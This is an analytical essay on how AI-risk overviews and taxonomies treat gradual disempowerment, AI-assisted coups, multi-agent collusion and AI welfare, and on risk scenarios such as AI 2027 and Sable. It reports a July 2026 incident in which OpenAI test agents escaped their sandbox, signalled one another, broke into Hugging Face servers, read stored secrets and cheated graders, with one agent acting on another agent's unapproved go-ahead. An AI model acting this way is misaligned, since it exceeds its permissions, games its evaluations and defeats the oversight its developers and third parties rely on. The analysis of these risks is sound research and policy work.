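Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another can make one of the problems worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. This is the hardest part of their argument to dismiss, because most people would suggest that kind of remedy. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. As a start, they propose measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

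Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan because one developer can't fix them alone. Chin includes gradual loss of control but largely agrees with them about the remedy, which has to come from managing how society adopts AI and from meeting people's basic needs. This is a fair reason to leave structural risks out of a company's technical plan, but not out of an overview for the public, whose readers include the voters and officials who would have to act.

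### Unrest

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that slows the decline. Workers, however, have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. The people whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced.

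The upheaval could even come before the technology. A widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could set off a crisis while most people still had jobs, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose story includes riots and wars, though they only speed up the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance and policing to make it much harder. The disagreement seems to be about timing, since a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. People would then have little to protest about until they had lost most of their leverage, though Jedlička thinks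 they might act earlier, based on what they expect to happen. The historical evidence for this hope is mixed, because the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes.

None of the repository's 24 subdomains is for unrest, so a framework can list lost jobs without mentioning how people react to them. No list can include every further effect, but this reaction could decide whether gradual disempowerment continues. It belongs in any account of that pathway, even if it doesn't need its own category.

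### Seizure of power by a few

Staging a coup or sustaining a dictatorship normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. If AI could do their work, a much smaller group could take power and keep it. This differs from gradual disempowerment because the group intends to take control and remains in charge afterwards.

The repository's 41% for power centralization overstates how often frameworks discuss AI-assisted coups. The subdomain also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a paper about one company's excessive profits counts as much as a paper about a coup. The frameworks present the risk as intentional in 35% of cases and unintentional in 33%, and leave this unclear in most of the rest. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues used the same broad definition, so their 18% estimate is not specific to AI-assisted coups.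 Still, 23.5% of them put power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to cyberattacks and weapons.

Some overviews leave out the risk that people will use AI to seize or entrench power, though Hendrycks and colleagues and Amodei discuss it. The defences for the omission are weak, because Google DeepMind's measures against insiders are meant for employees, and Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse excludes the developer. Governments and AI companies are best placed to seize power this way, and they write or commission many of the most influential lists of AI risks. An independent overview should cover what those lists leave out, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

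### Many AI systems at once

*The AI risk repository* describes three ways AI systems can fail together. They can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. In one set of simulations, driving models trained on American and Indian customs both tried to make way for emergency vehicles, but blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. They can also come into conflict, for example by escalating a military crisis. Or they can collude, as when language models hide messages in ordinary text and an equally capable overseer doesn't detect them.

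Specialists take interactions among AI systems more seriously than the 7% suggests. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranked research priorities by importance and tractability, work on these interactions consistently came near the top. Company frameworks are badly suited to this danger because a developer usually tests its own model, and two models that each pass can still fail together. As with gradual disempowerment, the developers' best excuse is that no single company can fix the problem, but that doesn't excuse a general overview.

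### Suffering of AI systems

Only two of the 74 frameworks mention AI welfare, the concern that AI systems might have experiences such as pain and that people might mistreat them. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems.

The usual definitions of catastrophe count human deaths and money, so they exclude harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem in their survey because none of the ten areas of harm on their scale included harm to an AI. They told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, but the experts found this difficult, and some disagreed about whether the harm in question was to AI systems or to people. Saeri and colleagues therefore left these ratings out of their main figures and explained why.

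An overview of dangers to humanity can leave out the suffering of AI systems without being inconsistent, just as it can leave out the suffering of animals. But it should state that the topic is outside its scope, because readers could otherwise take the omission as a judgement that the problem is small. If AI systems can suffer, the problem might be very large, because they are easy to copy.

### Should an overview be complete?

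Slattery argued in 2024 that people who rely on incomplete overviews may "develop collective blind spots" (quoted in FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*). This is a strong argument for anyone who needs a checklist, because an auditor loses a minute on an irrelevant item but could miss a disaster if an item is absent. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains for this kind of review.

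The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* is presented as "an accessible overview of threats from AI", and a general reader should find its seven domains, with a sentence on each, fairly easy to follow. The database behind them lists more than 1,700 risks, too many for that reader to go through. It also doesn't distinguish risks that could kill millions of people from those that would produce an offensive picture.

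By the repository's coding, Hendrycks and colleagues' shorter list covers six subdomains, including three of the five that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated most severe. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers 11, including two of the five. This comparison shouldn't carry much weight, because the coding is crude and the experts' top five scores lie within 0.05 points of one another on a five-point scale. But it suggests that writers who choose risks by severity can leave out many of them without losing the most severe ones.

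Saying what an overview leaves out matters more than its length. Bengio and colleagues explain why they dropped bias and privacy, and Chin says that the list of six is not complete. A short overview can do this in a paragraph. It can also cover the two most serious omissions without adding a category, since gradual disempowerment is a slow form of loss of control and an AI-assisted coup is misuse by powerful people. Both still need to be mentioned explicitly, because someone who knows loss of control only as a program escaping from a laboratory is unlikely to think of it when a government starts to depend on taxes from AI companies.

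## Do different taxonomies sort the same incident in the same way?

Different taxonomies agree only up to a point on how to sort the same incident. The best test case so far is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the main schemes have a category that fits it, but nearly all of them have a second that fits almost as well, so the choice depends on which part of the incident seems most important.

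### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The main one was a research model that it didn't plan to release. The models ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant them to work without open internet access. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running these models found ways to pass messages to one another and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

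*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the warnings that came before the breach. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and on 27 June staff looked into another alert and let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team closed the routes it knew about without realising what the agents had been doing. The tests resumed, and within days agents were online again.

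They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, inside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

The attack did limited immediate harm and was pointless. Most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating. They believed that the grading software would check how they had found them, but OpenAI's version didn't.

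### Six placings

Here is one defensible placing under each scheme, with the strongest alternative.

| Scheme | Placing | Reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | rogue AIs | the models cheated to pass a test, which is proxy gaming | organizational risks |
| Yampolskiy's grid | by mistake, before release | training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | independently |
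| TASRA | none; on a larger scale, type 4, willful indifference | OpenAI knew the danger and intended no harm | type 2, "bigger than expected" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI system, intentional, before release | the agents broke in to reach a goal | unintentional |
| *International AI Safety Report* | malfunctions (loss of control) | the models got round their controls and nobody had told them to | malicious use (cyberattacks) |
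| EU Code of Practice | loss of control | OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the models | cyber offence |

The Center for AI Safety, the international report and the EU Code all classify the incident in roughly the same way, as a system that people failed to control. They would probably still agree if someone else did the classifying. The other three schemes are harder to apply.

TASRA covers harm to a whole society, so strictly speaking it excludes the break-in. If the same failure had shut down a continent's hospitals, its category would depend on what OpenAI had expected. The company tracks cyberattacks as a possible source of severe harm, which points to willful indifference. But this was an internal research model, which points to type 2, since Critch and Russell give a laboratory leak as an example of that type. An investigator would need to know what people at OpenAI believed in June,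 and they may not all have believed the same thing.

The incident is hard to classify by intent in the MIT taxonomy, which defines intent in relation to a goal but doesn't specify whose. OpenAI certainly didn't want the break-in, but some of the agents seem to have known what they were doing. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then continued. A second hesitated until another agent sent it a go-ahead that no human had approved. A few refused to take part.

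Yampolskiy's grid fits this incident only in part. He warned that groups of collaborating AIs could be dangerous even if each member was safe, which fairly describes part of what happened. But he put that warning in the cell for systems that become dangerous independently after release, and the main model was never released.

These classifications can be compared with a real one from the OECD's incident monitor, which labels news stories automatically. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) calls the event a malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure. "Malfunction" matches the international report. "Critical infrastructure" is a stretch for a website that hosts AI models, and harm to property, another category in the OECD's definition of an incident, would have fitted better.

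### A rogue AI or a careless company?

OpenAI changed how it classified the break-in. Its first announcement, filed under "Security", called it a security incident (OpenAI, 2026). By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Outsiders disagreed in the same way. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this was a misaligned AI going rogue. It rejects the defence that the AI was only trying to do its task, because the same is true of the AI in the paperclip thought experiment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the company in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He writes that the "so-called rogue agents" do what they are programmed to do, and compares the case to the Ford Pinto.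 Hendrycks and colleagues used the Pinto to illustrate the AI race, so Marcus's comparison brings in a third category.

There is also evidence for that one. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

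There is a strong case for classifying the incident as an organisational failure. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could cut the main model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight, but they count against its interest because they suggest it could have prevented the break-in with tools it mostly already had.

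Yet even a careless company would not have caused an attack if its models had been well behaved. Better barriers may also work only for a while. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the incident a warning about both loss of control and the security of AI companies. That seems right, since misalignment led the agents to attack and the company's carelessness gave them weeks to do it.

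Some of the argument is only about what "rogue" means. Astral Codex Ten reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, July's agents were misbehaving but not rogue. Hendrycks and colleagues' category of rogue AI is much wider and includes the boat-racing agent, an example OpenAI also uses to explain what its own agents did.

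### A case with no culprit

In an invented case, a supermarket chain hands its purchasing to an AI system and cuts its prices by 4%, and its rivals have to do the same. Suppliers now get offers at any hour and have seconds to answer, so they automate too, followed by the hauliers and the banks that lend to them. Each decision is legal and fairly sensible. Fifteen years later, no company employs anyone who could run the business by hand. When a drought comes, the systems send food wherever it earns the most, and millions of people go hungry.

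This case is easy to place in the taxonomies that have a category for structural risk. Hendrycks and colleagues would put it under the AI race, and Critch and Russell would put it under diffusion of responsibility. The international report would class it as a systemic risk, but would have to split it between lost jobs and lost human autonomy.

The incident is harder to classify under the other taxonomies. Yampolskiy's grid has no column for competition. The MIT taxonomy can record the harm as unintentional and after release, but the cause could arguably be "human", "AI" or "other". None of the EU Code's four specified risks fits well, because each company could still switch off its own model. A developer might find the danger through the Code's open search, but would have little reason to think that its own product was the problem.

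The taxonomies conflict less on this case than on the real one, but they more often don't address it. That may be partly because the case is invented. In a real famine, e-mails from worried employees would leak, and some people would certainly call it negligence.

### What makes a taxonomy good?

A sound taxonomy covers the whole field without overlaps, and different people using it classify the same case the same way. To be useful, it should also have categories that require different remedies.

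No scheme passes all of these tests. TASRA does best at putting each case in exactly one category, but it covers only harm to whole societies and requires a good deal of guessing about what people intended. The MIT taxonomy also has a place for every case, using "other" for those that don't fit elsewhere. But a label such as "AI system, intentional, before release" gives no guidance on what to do about the harm.

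Hendrycks and colleagues' categories overlap the most and are the most useful for choosing remedies. If the break-in was a case of rogue AI, the remedy is to train models to stop when a task is impossible, which OpenAI says it is now doing. If it was an organisational failure, the remedy is clearer authority to halt a test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the AI race was to blame, neither measure is enough, because the pressure to release on time will return.

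The international report does not claim that its categories are exclusive or complete. Overlap causes few problems in the EU Code, because a developer has to assess all four specified risks and so needn't decide in advance whether a future break-in would count as loss of control or cyber offence.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether categories for incidents can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Judging by these six schemes, they probably can't, at least when the categories are causes. A disaster usually has several causes, so a scheme that puts each disaster in one category needs a rule for choosing among them. The Hugging Face case would be organisational under a rule that classifies by the earliest failure somebody noticed and could have corrected, because of what staff saw in May. It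 would be rogue AI under a rule that classifies by the last thing that went wrong. Either rule would work, but most of the schemes don't state one.

Sidhu and colleagues raise the further problem of deciding where an incident begins and ends. The Hugging Face case could be one incident that lasted from May to July, or several with different causes. They also point out that categories for future risks may fit records of past events badly, as TASRA's starting condition does here.

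### Do people agree in practice?

No published study seems to have had several people independently sort the same incidents under the Center for AI Safety's categories, Yampolskiy's grid or TASRA. The closest evidence is about the MIT repository's other taxonomy, which sorts by kind of harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares companies' disclosures with AI incidents, and labels each incident with one of the repository's 24 subdomains, among other things. On 100 incidents, an apparently automated coder agreed with a human at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 across all the labels. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds luck:

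κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.92 is very high.

This is encouraging, but it covers the easier question. People can usually agree that a fake video of a politician is disinformation without agreeing on who is to blame for it. The Hugging Face case would be difficult to classify even by subdomain, since at least five could apply: cyberattacks, security weaknesses, conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities and interactions among AI systems. It is also unusual because it happened before release. Only 2% of incidents in an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* were labelled that way, so high agreement on typical incidents may not extend to this one.

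Smaller exercises give lower figures. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people who had helped design a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to tag five incidents, and their agreement index averaged 0.71. The tracker uses a language model to label incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reported from spot checks that about 20% of the model's ratings of harm severity might differ from a human's by one or two points, and planned a fuller study.

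### Several labels at once

One reply is that overlap between categories is harmless because an incident can have several labels. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, hosts several taxonomies. As a compromise, *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, gives each incident exactly one combination of entity, intent and timing but allows any number of labels for the kind of risk.

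The reply is convincing when the aim is to learn from an accident. "Rogue AI", "organisational failure" and "race" all apply to the Hugging Face case, and each suggests something to fix, so an investigator who had to pick one would lose information. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar point about using several taxonomies together, since recording causes and recording harms help answer different questions.

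Giving an incident several labels works less well for counting. If one analyst gives the break-in three labels and another gives it one, the first will count more rogue AI from the same incidents. Extra labels also don't help with legal definitions, where somebody has to decide whether a duty applies. Booth reports that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the break-in because the state laws set their thresholds so high, and more labels wouldn't have changed that.

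Giving an incident several labels can also hide a disagreement about priorities. Marcus and Astral Codex Ten could both accept "rogue AI" and "organisational failure" as labels for the July 2026 incident and still disagree about whether to replace OpenAI's managers or change how it trains its models. A list of labels without weights doesn't help a company with a limited budget decide how much to spend on each problem.

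## Do people need a concrete story to understand the risk?

Most people probably need at least one concrete account of how AI could cause a catastrophe before the danger makes sense to them. The account doesn't have to be a story, though, and a good story can make a disaster seem likelier than it is. People also mean different things when they call a warning "too abstract":

- Lack of detail: readers don't learn who does what, or how one event leads to the next.
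- Distance in time: the danger seems so far off that it can wait.
- Lack of personal relevance: readers can't see how it would affect them or anyone they know.

A warning can have one of these faults without the others. A detailed story about an AI seizing the port of Rotterdam in 2140 could still fail to worry readers because it is set so far in the future. "AI could kill you by 2030" is immediate and personal, but it doesn't explain how that would happen.

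Different obstacles to understanding the risk call for different remedies. Someone who thinks the danger is a century away needs a forecast more than a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Book review*, about a 2025 book on extinction, argues that it is hard to assign probabilities sensibly without leaving at least a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within ten years. A familiar setting, such as the local hospital, may help people see how the risk could affect them. Only a lack of detail about how a catastrophe would happen calls for an account of the steps, and a diagram can sometimes provide that as well as a story can.

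### "How, exactly?"

In 2024, a member of an online forum about doing good wrote that they sympathized with worries about AI but struggled to picture a catastrophe. Colleagues, friends and relatives had the same trouble. The writer asked for examples of about 500 words that a journalist could adapt for The New York Times or Fox News. The AI had to be powerful but limited, because the intended readers already doubted that anyone would build an all-powerful one. Each example had to explain four things:

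- what people built the AI to do, and why they thought it was worth releasing;
- what it did wrong;
- how it physically harmed people, and why nobody could stop it;
- why even thoughtful designers might not have seen the problem coming.

The writer praised pages from the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours and Vox, but thought they weren't succinct, tangible or compelling enough for a general audience. This criticism is fair for the Center's web summary, which leaves out the stories in the full paper.

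The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 now meets most of this request for a concrete story. But the agents physically harmed nobody, and a sceptical reader probably finds physical harm hardest to imagine.

In September 2026, many more people began asking how AI could kill us. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* attributes that month's wave of anxiety to his resignation. His warning was hard to dismiss as distant or irrelevant, so reporters asked how it would happen. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" On American public radio, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) asked whether it could happen, "and if so, how?"

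Some answers explained much more than others. Scribner described two broad paths, in which people turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A rogue system might attack infrastructure on an unprecedented scale while evading oversight. This is another short taxonomy, and a reader who didn't already understand "loss of control" may still not understand it. Scribner also collected estimates of the chance of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton called such figures "a wild guess", and a percentage is little help to someone who can't picture the event.

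The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more specific in *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP article published by Geo News. He said an AI that saw people as obstacles could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to persuade people to start a nuclear war. He added that these fears don't concern today's systems, and that he considered human misuse the greater risk over the next year or two.

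Klare (2026) opened *How AI Could Kill Us All* with real incidents and treated the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI is likely to pursue its own interests. A real incident makes a good opening, but these agents broke in to do well on a test that people had set them. The break-in is evidence that AI can pursue a given goal by means nobody wanted, and much weaker evidence that it has ambitions of its own.

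A fourth writer wanted a more exact kind of answer. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained that the warnings didn't identify the parts of the risk, which a common formula multiplies together:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what could be lost, and V (vulnerability) is how badly the hazard would damage it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of happening in the next decade, that all 8 billion people are exposed, and that it would kill 5% of them. The expected loss is 0.02 × 8 billion × 0.05, or 8 million lives. If AI doubled the chance of the pandemic, the expected loss would rise to 16 million lives. Vaccines and protective equipment that halved the death rate would bring it back to 8 million.

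This is close to Benthall's main objection. In most of the stories, the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it more likely. If somebody could design a terrible virus with AI, somebody could probably design it without AI a little later. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, therefore finds it strange that the warnings cause so much alarm about AI and so little about public health or nuclear disarmament.

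The objection is right about remedies, since better defences against pandemics would help no matter who or what made the virus. It is weaker on timing, because if the defences take fifteen years to build, a virus that arrives in five years is far more dangerous than the same virus in twenty. A virus also doesn't respond when people develop a vaccine, whereas an AI that wanted people dead could try something else.

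Benthall asks how vulnerable people really are to the second danger, in which AI dominates humanity. An AI needs electricity and spare parts, which people could sabotage, and somebody has to pay its running costs. Most popular accounts focus on what AI could do and give very little attention to how people would respond.

### Mapping the steps

Pathway modelling explains how AI could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't use fictional characters. Chin describes each of six risks along seven dimensions, then maps the steps from hazard to harm. The table gives Chin's descriptions of three of these risks.

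| Dimension | What it asks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | did somebody mean to cause harm? | yes | varies | no |
| Competency | did the AI do something unwanted well, or fail at something wanted? | did it well | did it well | varies |
| Entity | do people or AI systems cause the harm? | people | AI | varies |
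| Polarity | does one agent cause it, or do many? | one | one | many |
| Linearity | do causes follow in a line, or feed back on one another? | line | line | feedback |
| Reach | does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | stays | stays | stays |
| Order | is it a direct effect, or a side effect of an earlier one? | direct | direct | varies |

The other three risks cover the remaining combinations. Cyberattacks resemble the weapons, except that an AI could carry one out alone. Environmental damage from data centres affects outsiders, and a war caused by an AI race is a second-order effect.

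The dimensions help an expert choose measures. For example, a danger that involves many agents calls for a map of how they interact. Some of the labels are debatable. Chin counts harm from a biological weapon as staying with those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would have had nothing to do with the model or the attacker. For gradual loss of control, Chin's summary table lists the AI as competent and the effect as direct, but the detailed description leaves both open.

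The steps are more useful to a non-specialist. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, which comes from Kulveit and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that can do many kinds of work. This is the hazard.
2. The systems are useful, so their use spreads widely.
3. They displace people from jobs that are worth paying for. This is the event.
4. People can no longer afford what they need to survive.
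5. They lose control over their own lives. This is the consequence.

A reader can now say exactly where they disagree. An economist might doubt step 3, because earlier machines created jobs as well as destroying them. Someone else might accept step 3 but expect governments to pay everyone an income, which would block step 4. Chin would put most of the protection at these later steps, because step 1 is hard to block when people want capable AI.

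The pathway describes only how a catastrophe could happen. It has no date, place or people for the reader to care about, so someone who finds AI risk distant or irrelevant may still feel that way after reading it.

Chin's pathway for sudden loss of control is less detailed. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its building of biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is extinction. Chin explains that writers on this danger seldom work out the physical steps because they mostly want to prevent superintelligence or make sure it shares human aims. Chin compares the scenario to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew an elected government. The coup shows how fast control can disappear, but the soldiers already had tanks and aircraft, while an AI would have to acquire weapons first.

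Sceptics most want to hear about that part of the pathway, and Chin had to take it from a work of fiction.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as fiction. It begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. It then follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. Progress speeds up, China is close behind, and OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system doesn't share its makers' aims. In the "race" ending, the company continues anyway, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it slows down, and people survive.

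The plot works only if automating AI research speeds it up enormously, rivalry makes stopping feel too dangerous, and methods for checking an AI's goals lag behind its abilities.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and aren't recommending the scenario they describe. They found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague", so they gave dates and numbers, even though this meant showing only one of many possible futures. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and received comments on drafts from more than 100 people. They still call the task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of World War III.

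The title of AI 2027 could mislead readers about when its forecasters expected AGI. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because someone can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still think it will probably arrive after 2027.

Dates and numbers also let other people check the predictions, and Kokotajlo has done some of the checking himself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

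| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Since then, the forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

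The biggest change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

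Outsiders have also changed their minds. In 2025 a group of forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario, concluded that events would take longer than it predicted, and found the story far-fetched. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that most other forecasts over the previous 18 months had predicted progress that was too slow.

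This is a strong record for a story that many readers could have dismissed as science fiction, and it is a good reason to take the scenario's account of AI research seriously. It is much weaker evidence for the ending, because the predictions checked so far concern revenue, test scores and the speed of research. Someone could predict all three correctly and still be wrong about whether an AI would want to kill people or would succeed.

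### Sable

The other well-known story doesn't try to predict dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell it in the second of the three parts of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control, secretly gathers resources and eventually wipes out humanity.

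*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story "isn't a prediction". It explains that the book includes the story because some people feel the danger more strongly when they imagine one particular path to catastrophe, and because it ties together the abstract arguments in the first part. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that ten stories, or a hundred, might be even more convincing, but there was no time or space to write them.

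Unlike its predecessors, Sable has a human-like long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. A reader might reasonably ask whether the disaster depends on these abilities. The video channel AI in Context removed both when it retold the story, as it explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling. The channel's makers thought that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

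A useful way to test any scenario is to remove a detail and see whether the disaster still follows. If it does, the risk doesn't depend on that detail. In the Sable scenario, the disaster doesn't seem to depend on human-like memory, but it clearly depends on Sable's hostile aims.

Critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories in place of evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on their book, argues that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fictional, and that the underlying theoretical arguments are vague. A review in Lawfare finds the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

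The story can't help answer any of these questions, because Yudkowsky and Soares had to assume the answers to write it. They assumed that Sable has the wrong aims, that it wins, and that nothing beforehand prepares people to stop it. They could reply that the first part of the book makes their arguments and the story only illustrates them. But a reader may remember the story and forget the arguments, which are the stronger part of the book.

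### Good stories and likely ones

One person who replied to the 2024 forum request rejected its premise, writing that most of the danger probably lies in events that would not make a clear or intelligible story. They quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom argued that people get much of their picture of the future from films and novels, so events that make a good plot seem familiar and therefore realistic. Hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes beat back an army of robots, but it would make a less interesting film.

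Bostrom concluded that correcting for this bias means giving less weight to dramatic disasters and more to dull ones, and that it could even raise the total probability of disaster. Sceptics sometimes draw nearly the opposite conclusion and dismiss warnings about AI because they resemble *The Terminator*. By Bostrom's reasoning, Chin's slow slide into unemployment deserves more attention than its entertainment value would attract, and Sable perhaps deserves less.

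Vivid accounts also mislead because people often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than the broader category that contains it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although any case that fit the second description also fit the first.

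The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. Similarly, each cause added to an AI scenario makes the sequence easier to follow but less likely to happen exactly as described. Writers need those causes to explain a mechanism, so it is sensible for them to warn readers not to judge a scenario's probability by how easy it is to imagine.

Real incidents don't have this problem, since they have already happened, but they can mislead people in the other direction. In an earlier essay, *Cognitive biases*, Yudkowsky noted that people who live with small, regular floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. Similarly, someone who learns that a rogue AI broke into Hugging Face's servers, read some passwords and was then shut out could easily conclude that loss of control gets no worse than that.

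### When a reader rejects one detail

Russell's examples of what a superhuman AI might do include removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Many readers will find this absurd, and some will dismiss the rest of the warning too. Any concrete story can have this effect, because each detail gives a doubtful reader something to reject.

How much a wrong detail weakens the argument depends on which detail it is. If nobody could remove the oxygen, an AI could still spread a virus, so the argument loses only one example. Other objections apply to every scenario. In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, Archer (2026) grants for the sake of argument that AI becomes far cleverer than people and decides to get rid of them, but objects that killing every one of more than eight billion people is harder than ending civilization. This is a serious objection to claims of extinction but a much weaker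 one to claims of catastrophe, since a disaster that left a few million survivors would still be the worst in history.

Some writers avoid the problem by not describing how a catastrophe would happen. Russell compares people facing a superintelligent AI to chimpanzees, who probably couldn't list the ways that humans might wipe them out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that if almost all pathways lead to one endpoint, people can predict the endpoint without knowing which pathway the world will take.

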